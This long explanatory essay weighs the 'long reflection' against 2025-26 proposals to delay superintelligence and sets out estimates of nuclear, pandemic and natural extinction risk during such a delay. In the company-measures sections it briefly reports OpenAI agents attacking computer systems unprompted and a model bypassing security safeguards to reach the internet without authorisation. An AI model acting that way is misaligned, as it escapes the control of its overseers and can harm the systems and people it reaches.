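# Deliberating about superintelligence while other catastrophic risks continue

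## What is the long reflection, and why was it to come after existential security?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, after making itself safe from catastrophe, takes as long as it needs to work out what is worth doing before it makes irreversible choices. Its main proponents are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. MacAskill described the idea in interviews in 2018, and Ord gave it a central place in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on risks to humanity's future. Their usual example of an irreversible choice was whether and how to settle other stars. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field.

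An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that a slow drift would not count. If people follow a poor path for millions of years while they could still turn back, they fail to achieve their potential, but there is no moment at which they lose it. Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low.

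Ord divides humanity's long-term strategy into three stages. People first reach existential security, then reflect on the best use of humanity's potential, and finally act on the result. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* opens with the passage of *The Precipice* that introduces the second stage, where Ord writes that security would give humanity "room to breathe". He thinks people need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each bold and possibly irreversible step, but he does not ask them to finish the reflection before they do anything.

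MacAskill's case for such a period starts from past moral errors. People in earlier ages held, with great confidence, views that now look abominable. Aristotle devoted himself to ethics and still defended slavery, because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. The present generation is probably making similarly serious mistakes, and a civilisation that spread to the stars before finding its mistakes would take them with it.

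Proposed lengths for the long reflection differ by a factor of thousands. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and her co-authors in the Global Priorities Institute's 2019 research agenda, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill in 2018. Ord later wrote that the reflection would ideally take thousands of years, in a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post by Wei Dai, who writes on philosophy and AI risk.

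These spans are short compared with the time available. MacAskill put the time left to life on Earth at half a billion to a billion years, with far longer before the stars burn out. Ten thousand years is one hundred-thousandth of a billion, equivalent to about seven hours in a life of eighty years. Delay would lose some of humanity's future, but by Ord's calculation humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of it. Once survival is secure, then, choosing slowly would do very little harm compared with choosing wrongly, which could lose nearly everything. The figures are better read as how long humanity could spend deliberating than as forecasts of how long it will take.

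Ord expects most of ordinary life to carry on during the long reflection. He compares the period to the Renaissance, with intellectual projects that run for centuries across many fields. He does not expect it to be serene. When Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, suggested that the reflection might look much like politics, Ord agreed that present political discourse falls far short of what the reflection would need, which is to reach conclusions that people a thousand years later could still accept.

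### Why security came first

Ord explained this order by comparing it with fire safety. If humanity acted as one coordinated agent, it would put out the fires and install alarms and sprinklers before considering how to use its resources. The long reflection prepares for a future that a catastrophe partway through would destroy. Extinction would also kill the people reflecting and waste everything they had learned. Ord thinks the two tasks differ in urgency as well, because only people alive now can get humanity through the present danger, whereas a later generation can decide what an ideal world would be.

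The length of the reflection adds to the case, and a little mathematics shows by how much. Call the hazard rate *h*: the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If *h* stays constant, the chance of surviving to year *T* is

exp(−*hT*)

and the cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point before year *T*, is one minus that. Take a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year and a period of 50 years. Then *hT* is 0.05, the chance of survival is 95.1 percent, and the cumulative risk is 4.9 percent. (Simply adding up fifty yearly risks gives 5 percent, slightly too much, because it also counts catastrophes in years that an earlier catastrophe would have prevented anyone from reaching.)

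The same hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year is uncomfortable over 50 years, but humanity would almost certainly not survive it over the spans that Ord and MacAskill had in mind. The chance of surviving a reflection of ten thousand years would be about one in 22,000. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the rate would have to be about one in a million a year, a thousand times lower. For the same chance of surviving a reflection of a million years, it would have to be a hundred times lower again.

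Ord makes the same point with averages. At a constant risk of 2 percent per century, he told his interviewers, humanity would last about 50 centuries on average. He estimates the risk this century at about one in six, and at that rate the average would be about six centuries. He therefore thinks the present dangerous period can last only a handful of centuries, ending either when people reduce the risk or when a catastrophe occurs. If the risk were only 1 percent, he said, the period could perhaps go on for a very long time.

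The rate need not be constant, and the hope is that it will fall. If it changes, the sum of the yearly rates replaces *hT*. A hazard that started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every fifty years would add up to a cumulative risk of only about 7 percent over all future time, whereas one that stayed at 0.1 percent would make catastrophe nearly certain in the end. This is why Ord's definition requires both that the risk be low and that it stay low.

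### Would a long reflection need a world government?

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that the proposal is dangerous. He says large social changes mostly come from many small, correlated choices that nobody makes as a single decision. Within a few decades, such changes can become extremely hard to undo, even where reversal is possible in principle. Irreversible change in this sense is therefore common, and preventing it for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few localised risks such as nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson says this would amount to world government. He also worries that people would grow used to a static world of discussion and come to think it proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prevent it from ending, and it might go on forever.

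In his 2026 comments, Ord replied that Hanson attacks a straw man. He said that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technologies and choices until people had proved them safe or finished reflecting. The restraint would apply to radical steps, such as building superintelligence or dispersing humanity across the galaxy. Ord did write in *The Precipice* that progress in most areas would continue.

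Other defenders have tried to rule out only changes that are irreversible even in principle, which would leave people free to make many that are merely very hard to undo. This rule is hard to apply because, with enough effort and coordination, almost anything short of extinction could be reversed. Someone must still decide how difficult a reversal has to be before the rule covers a change. Some defenders accept that the reflection might become a permanent regime, and still prefer that to extinction or to a future in which competition has eliminated most of what people now value.

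Hanson's argument is strong against a general freeze but much weaker against a short list of prohibited acts because, as he acknowledges, preventing a few exceptional, localised risks takes far less control. How strongly it applies to a ban on superintelligence alone depends on how many people could build it and how visible their work would be.

Felix Stocker (2020) raises a different difficulty in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. He doubts that anyone could reach existential security before making the choices that the reflection is supposed to examine. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war, the best understood of the risks, might require a global government or a single dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create such an order is the kind of question that people were meant to reflect on first. MacAskill's suggestion that the participants might have enhanced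 their own intelligence raises the same problem, because whether to alter human nature is another of those questions.

Stocker also doubts that the arrangement would be stable. Whoever defected first, for example by setting out for the stars, might gain more than they expected to gain by waiting. If others knew this, they would expect the reflection to fail, which would give them a reason to defect too.

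Ord had seen part of this problem. In *The Precipice* he recommends that humanity keep its options open and lock in as little as possible, and he notices that a binding commitment to avoid existential catastrophe itself locks something in. He proposes accepting a small constraint now to avoid much larger ones later, perhaps in the form of a constitution that later generations could change, though with great difficulty. That works if the constraint is small, but it does not answer Stocker if security requires a world government. In 2026 Ord granted that eliminating every trap first and reflecting second is "a simplification", but maintained that the order is roughly right.

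### Superintelligence and the reversed order

In 2020, around the time *The Precipice* came out, readers raised a further problem with Ord in an online question session. One asked whether, to avoid disastrously misaligned AI, people might have to make choices that are hard to reverse, and so need some idea in advance of what they ultimately value. Another asked how a long reflection could be compatible with aligned AI, meaning AI that acts in accordance with human values. The difficulty is greatest if an aligned superintelligence provides the security. People could then reflect safely only after building it, but it could do much of the thinking for them, or speed it up so much that the reflection would no longer be long. The second reader concluded that most of the reflection on values would have to happen before anyone created the AI, and so before the security arrived.

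In 2026 Dai asked Ord whether the reflection was meant to come before or after superintelligence. Ord answered that he had pictured it before, and thought that MacAskill had too. He wrote that humanity does not have to bear the risk of getting to superintelligence, and that in an ideally managed world people would develop many narrower and safer tools to help them think, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and Mathematica. On this account existential security has to come from something other than superintelligence, such as better institutions, arms control and defences against disease.

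MacAskill's interviews of 2018 match Ord's recollection less closely. He spoke of a society with far greater technological power and "vast intelligence", which had solved the control of AI and had AI systems running the economy. AI agents would construct moral arguments, and people would make the judgements. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay on what to aim for in the transition to superintelligence, MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, a stage of society that is on track for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He lists very low catastrophic risk among its possible ingredients but does not make a ban on superintelligence a condition.

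Dai disagrees with both of them. He thinks humanity's deeper problem is that it is bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and does not notice. Even if it were safe from every outside threat, it could talk itself into a bad outcome or become overconfident and stop reflecting too early. Dai therefore expects existential security to arrive only once the long process of self-correction is mostly complete. Ord replied that he would expect such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and that moral thought has progressed over three thousand years, often in very hard circumstances and without formal structure. His reply supports the view that people can reflect in a dangerous world, but it is less reassuring about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which did not exist for almost all of that time.

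The order is reversed if people have to decide about superintelligence before they are secure against other catastrophic risks. They would temporarily prohibit superintelligence but allow tool AI, which answers questions, makes predictions or produces designs within a bounded task and does not pursue open-ended goals of its own. During this tool-only period, they would deliberate about whether and how to build superintelligence. Current proposals differ in how long the delay would last and what would end it, but in all of them it would begin while the world still has nuclear arsenals, the means to engineer pathogens, and AI systems that more and more people use.

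People in a tool-only period would face a narrower question than the one Ord and MacAskill set. They could judge whether a particular way of building superintelligence was acceptably safe, or who should control it, without first settling what is ultimately of value. That is a reason to hope for an answer within decades. But the choice of how to build superintelligence may settle much about the values that guide the future, so the larger questions would soon enter the discussion.

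In Ord's sequence, an extra century of thought also adds almost no risk. In the reversed sequence, each year of deliberation carries the background hazard, the hazard rate from all sources other than the creation of superintelligence. This is a state risk, which grows with the time people spend in a condition, whereas building superintelligence is a transition risk, which comes from making the change. If the background hazard were 0.1 percent a year, extending a tool-only period from 20 years to 50 would raise the cumulative risk from 2.0 percent to 4.9 percent, and the additional deliberation would have to improve the eventual decision enough to outweigh that increase.

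## Who proposes to delay superintelligence now, for how long, and until what?

In 2025 and 2026, campaigners, researchers and AI companies published proposals to slow the approach to superintelligence. Some would delay it for decades by treaty, while the delays that companies have so far imposed on themselves last weeks. Only a few proposals would create a tool-only period. The others would let AI systems keep improving steadily, but more slowly.

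### What would stay allowed

The clearest tool-only proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He would let companies keep building tool AI but ban systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. The ban would cover an agent that could run a company by itself, but not a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because that program works on one kind of problem and waits for someone to use it.

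The institute also published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, which calls for a ban in about thirty words. The ban would cover only superintelligence, so companies could still build general agents as capable as people, which Aguirre would bar. The signatories do not say how anyone would enforce the line between such agents and superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that deals mostly with enforcement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in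 a training run. The coalition would prohibit new runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 that was near but not at the frontier, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, about four times the limit. The leading developers' largest runs had already far exceeded it.

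A limit on computation alone would not stop progress, because better training methods produce better models from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They want development to stop before AI systems can automate AI research. People could keep using existing models.

This comes close to a tool-only period, but it would hold AI at a level of capability, whereas Aguirre would exclude a type of system. The difference has grown since 2025, because developers' strongest models now work as agents. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Scher and colleagues want to preserve current applications that are safe, so a coalition that froze AI today would have to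 decide whether such agents count as safe.

The best-known alternative lets capabilities keep rising. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario whose authors present it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors call this course Plan A, and they call a longer halt of the kind MIRI's researchers want Plan S. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how Plan A would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

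1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, of which the forecasters think they could find 98.5 percent.
2. They move the chips into data centres that both sides can inspect.
3. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on capability, both at the same rate, and companies go on training and selling models beneath it.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. These AIs work on alignment inside secured data centres that they cannot leave.
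5. Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them limited powers over government. Superintelligence comes later.

Under Plan A, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8 percent of people in the United States would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. People would be deliberating about superintelligence while most of them lost their jobs, a much harder setting than the one Aguirre has in mind.

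The companies' proposals are less restrictive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed in its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would still permit superintelligence itself.

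### How long the delay would last, and who would end it

| Proposal | Length of the delay | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | No fixed length | A deliberate decision to go further |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No fixed length | Broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues (Plan S) | Potentially decades | Solutions to the critical problems of alignment |
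| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | About ten years, to 2040 | Very high confidence that the AIs are aligned |
| Amodei | Perhaps "an extra year or two" | Safety work that has caught up with capabilities |
| OpenAI | None stated | Adequate safeguards at each successive threshold |

Most of these delays would end when a condition is met, so much depends on who judges whether it has been. The Statement on Superintelligence requires separate judgements from scientists and the public, and either group could keep the ban in place. This gives the public more power than any of the other proposals do, but it is also open to Hanson's objection to the long reflection, that a group could prolong the wait indefinitely by refusing its consent. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by a council, with the United States and China as its first members. In practice those two governments would probably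 decide when superintelligence had become safe enough, whatever the rest of the world thought.

The length of Plan A comes mainly from how long its authors expect a treaty to hold. Alexander fears that the deal would collapse, that a government could use hidden chips to build a dangerous AI, or that cheaper computing would put such an AI within reach of many more people. The forecasters estimate that a government which had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours a short pause, on the different ground that people now alive would lose by a long one.)

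The AI Futures Project, which announced Plan A, is open to a longer halt. When a reader pressed it on Plan S in the discussion after the announcement, it replied that Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. Another participant described a variant that would restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue, and thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. A reader's *Executive summary* of the scenario quotes the project as saying that the choice between the two plans might depend on one's optimism about a lasting deal between the United States and China, and on one's view of technical alignment. A treaty designed for ten years is of little use to someone who thinks alignment needs thirty years of work. But if a treaty would probably fail after ten years, it is safer to plan for what people can finish in that time.

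### What the companies have done

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown how a more capable swarm might do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies and governments in democracies set common limits on the rate of progress, and that those governments then seek agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

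OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, after one of them bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised access to the internet. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's claim that the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced two delays at Anthropic. One postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment,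 was moving over a hundred more, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets such a period at 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers and lets an agency lengthen it.

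Outsiders cannot easily check either measure. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and so escapes the 14-day rule. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale in October. It takes this as evidence that the company did move something, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could in principle verify both measures.

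The AI Futures Project replied the next day with estimates of how much time these measures would buy. Its forecasters model the arrival of two levels of capability: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results, all with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
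|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are generous, since for the longer wait Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. The delays are short because developers would keep working with their existing models during each wait. On his figures, a waiting period delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by up to twice that. Lifland did not estimate the effect of much longer waits, but if the same ratio held, a ten-year delay would need a waiting period of several years after every new model.

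The six-week pause in pretraining gains even less time by this measure. Lifland's model estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Amodei is describing how far the pause sets Anthropic back in a race, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI would arrive. Lifland's measure is the relevant one for people who want time to deliberate.

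The pace of development also reduces what a short delay can achieve. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At twice the speed, a delay of the same length covers twice as much progress but gives people no more time to think about it.

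Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If China were determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

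Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that the first reason applies only to a pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. He also says Amodei does not explain why he believes safe development is possible. This second objection is more serious, because the whole case for a delay of months depends on that belief.

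### Time for research or time for a public decision

Most of these proposals would buy time mainly for alignment research. Amodei hopes that a year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time, whereas today's models give them plenty to study. If he is right, a complete freeze would eventually become less useful as researchers exhausted what they could learn from existing models. Plan A goes further by having AIs as capable as the best human experts do most of the research. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, consider alignment research too immature to rely on and think developers should stop before AI can automate AI research.

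To make public decisions, voters and governments need time, information and some way of reaching agreement, but they may need little from more capable AI. A tool-only period has its clearest advantage for these decisions, and Aguirre and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence come closest to proposing one for that purpose. The signatories would keep superintelligence banned until the public agreed to lift the ban, even if scientists had already solved the safety problem.

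The companies also mention public choice. Amodei welcomes the time that pacing would give for "necessary public deliberations", though he would use it mainly for research. Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and would raise the limits as safety measures and human abilities improve. But it has not proposed a procedure for society to decide. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of how far AI may exceed human ability before restrictions should apply.

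A few people want to use the time for something even slower, making the deliberators themselves more capable. In the discussion of Plan A, one reader argued that raising human intelligence was the main thing humanity could do with extra decades, comparing this to not making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired. One of Plan A's authors replied that a large rise across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60. The reader also wanted to leave later decisions to the wiser people this would produce, so on this view even Plan S might be too short.

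### Other dangers in the meantime

Several of the proposals focus mainly on dangers from AI. Aguirre's central worry is a race among a few large companies to automate human work. Scher and colleagues discuss war, engineered pathogens and oppressive surveillance, but as dangers that more capable AI tools could make more likely. They think humanity would probably survive such disasters and that a halt would reduce them too. They list the drawbacks of their agreement as the loss of useful AI, some openings for authoritarian power, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information and losses to industry. They don't include nuclear war or a pandemic unrelated to AI, although either could happen during the decades the agreement might last.

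Alexander makes an argument that the scenario's main text leaves out, and he presents it as his own. Over a five-year period, he worries much less about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics than about dangerous AI. But as the delay continues, alignment work lowers the risk from AI while the danger from everything else accumulates, and at some point further waiting does more harm than good. He guesses that this point is decades away rather than centuries, slightly later than the limit set by the treaty's fragility. He gives no numbers for either risk.

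In Alexander's account of what happens around 2040, people would give aligned AIs, still well short of superintelligence, control over things like launching nuclear weapons, while human governments kept charge of ordinary policy. If a leader tried to start a nuclear war for no reason, the AIs would refuse. With that danger much reduced, Alexander thinks humanity could reasonably wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs said they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

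This would partly restore Ord's order, since the longest wait would come after humanity had reduced its other risks. But people would first have to decide whether to trust an AI with nuclear weapons, and they would have to do so during the 2030s, without that AI's protection.

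## How much danger would remain while people deliberate?

Several researchers have tried to quantify the dangers that Alexander did not. Their estimates vary widely, partly because they cover different disasters. Some are for the chance of an existential catastrophe, and others are for the chance of a disaster that kills millions of people but leaves survivors who could rebuild. Even the lesser disasters could end any careful discussion of superintelligence.

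### Estimates of existential catastrophe

The best-known estimates are Ord's in *The Precipice*. He puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. These are his judgements after weighing the evidence on each danger, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, quote his caution that they show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". The AI figure already allows for a serious effort to make AI safe, as McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, so Ord's estimate would be higher without that effort.

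Only the natural part of the total risk has much evidence behind it. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of time humans have survived to estimate how high the natural extinction rate could be. They assumed a constant yearly rate, as in the survival formula for the long reflection. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. They then used a looser standard, excluding any rate that would have given humanity less than a one in ten chance of surviving, and got a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying that standard to the two million years the genus *Homo* has existed lowered the limit to 1 in 870,000.

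Only a species that had survived could do this calculation, so a long record might reflect luck rather than a low risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled this bias by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language, before they could do science. If that step could happen by chance at any time, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. This is because, if extinction were very likely, the species that survived would mostly be those that had developed science early, and they would have only a short history. The correction becomes large only if early success is nearly impossible, which the three researchers find implausible. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a different worry from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not.

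The same method is almost useless for nuclear weapons. People have lived with them for 81 years, which by the one-in-ten standard excludes only rates above about 2.8 percent a year. A rate of 1 percent a year is easily consistent with that record, and it would still make a catastrophe about 63 percent likely within a century.

Researchers therefore have to rely on judgement for human-made dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) summarises the most ambitious attempt to collect such judgements, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, to estimate various dangers. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and could revise their answers.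 The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000.

The median expert estimated a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction from all causes by 2100. The median superforecaster estimated 9 percent and 1 percent. For nuclear weapons alone, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports median estimates of 8 percent for catastrophe and 0.55 percent for extinction among specialists, compared with 4 percent and 0.074 percent among superforecasters.

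The organisers handled engineered and natural diseases differently, asking about them in private surveys without discussion because they feared that written arguments would spread dangerous ideas. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that the median specialist put the chance of extinction from disease at 1.01 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.012 percent.

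Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 0.1 percent, is close to the superforecasters' 0.074 percent. His estimate for pandemics is more than 200 times theirs and about three times the specialists'. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is over 30 times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times more likely than an engineered pathogen to cause extinction.

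### From a century's risk to a yearly rate

To compare these estimates with a delay of some particular length, one needs a yearly rate. If *P* is the chance of a catastrophe in a hundred years and the hazard rate is constant, then

*h* = −ln(1 − *P*)/100

This is the same survival formula, solved for *h*. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 over the century becomes 0.18 percent a year, or about 1 in 550. If the rate changes over time, as it does in the models in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the formula gives its average over the century.

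A tool-only period would remove the risk from superintelligence for as long as the ban held. Subtracting Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his 1 in 6 total leaves 1 in 15 a century, or 0.069 percent a year. This slightly understates the remaining risk, because in some of Ord's possible futures an AI catastrophe happens before another one could. Treating AI and the other dangers as independent gives 1 − (5/6)/(9/10), or 7.4 percent a century and 0.077 percent a year. On Ord's figures, then, the remaining risk is about 0.07 or 0.08 percent a year, roughly two fifths of his total. That adds up to about 1.5 percent over 20 years and about 3.5 percent over 50.

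Even this estimate may be too low for a world without superintelligence. McAleese notes that an aligned superintelligence could prevent most other catastrophes. If Ord's estimates include futures in which one arrives this century and does so, the danger in those futures falls partway through, so a century without superintelligence would be somewhat riskier than his remainder implies. Half of that remainder also comes from a single judgement, the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Most of the other half comes from other human-made dangers, some not yet identified.

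The tournament's forecasts give much lower rates. The specialists' medians for extinction by nuclear weapons and by disease add up to about 1.6 percent by 2100, or 0.02 percent a year. The superforecasters' medians add up to less than 0.1 percent, or about 0.001 percent a year. Over a 50-year delay, the risk would be about 3.5 percent on Ord's figures, 1 percent on the specialists' and 0.05 percent on the superforecasters'. The comparison is rough, because adding medians is crude and Ord also counts unidentified dangers and permanent collapse. Natural extinction adds at most about 0.0001 percent a year, which is very small compared with all of these rates except the superforecasters'.

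### How far to trust the numbers

In 2008 a group of experts on catastrophic risk gave a 19 percent chance of extinction before 2100, most of it from future technologies, which is close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that the experts' answers were subjective too, so the survey supports his estimate less than it seems to. They also report that the philosopher David Thorstad considers Ord's figure for engineered pandemics too high, and that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", though they could not exclude it.

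The tournament had few specialists, and the organisers did not choose them at random. Only 14 worked on biological risk, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey. Williams warns that they do not represent the field, because the organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that, according to the full report, about 42 percent of all the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take such questions seriously.

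The public's estimates of the probability of extinction were also about six orders of magnitude lower when the organisers asked for odds of "1 in" some number instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect would be larger than most of the disagreements between those two groups.

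Four months of argument left both sides of those disagreements roughly where they had started, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war. They may share a sound view of human weakness, or they may just be more pessimistic about everything.

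Accuracy so far does not settle whether to trust the superforecasters or the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. It reports that they were about equally accurate, and that accuracy on these short-run questions was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. On four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent. This is a reason to think the superforecasters' figure for disease is too low, if AI makes it easier to design pathogens.

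Leaving out superintelligence removes one large source of disagreement. In a 2023 follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while 11 sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The tournament's specialists and superforecasters came closest to agreeing on nuclear war. But the specialists' estimate of extinction from disease was more than 80 times the superforecasters', so anyone estimating the danger of waiting has to decide which group to believe.

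### Where the dangers stand in 2026

All of these forecasts predate the events of 2026. The world had about 12,500 nuclear warheads in 2023, down from over 70,000 in the 1980s, and the United States and Russia held nearly nine tenths of them. New START, the last treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and its terms did not allow a second extension. The two governments can still choose to respect its limits, but they are no longer obliged to.

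Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The most worried participants often mentioned the weakening of arms control, conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. They knew when New START would expire, so their estimates probably partly allow for it.

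Biological danger is harder to track because much of the relevant knowledge also serves medicine, and a programme to misuse it would be secret. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins expect advances in biology to lower the cost of an attack and the skill it requires, perhaps bringing a global disaster within the reach of small groups. They note that few groups would want one, though there have been exceptions, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make an anthrax weapon. Many of the tournament's forecasters doubted that states would pursue biological weapons, which are difficult to aim.

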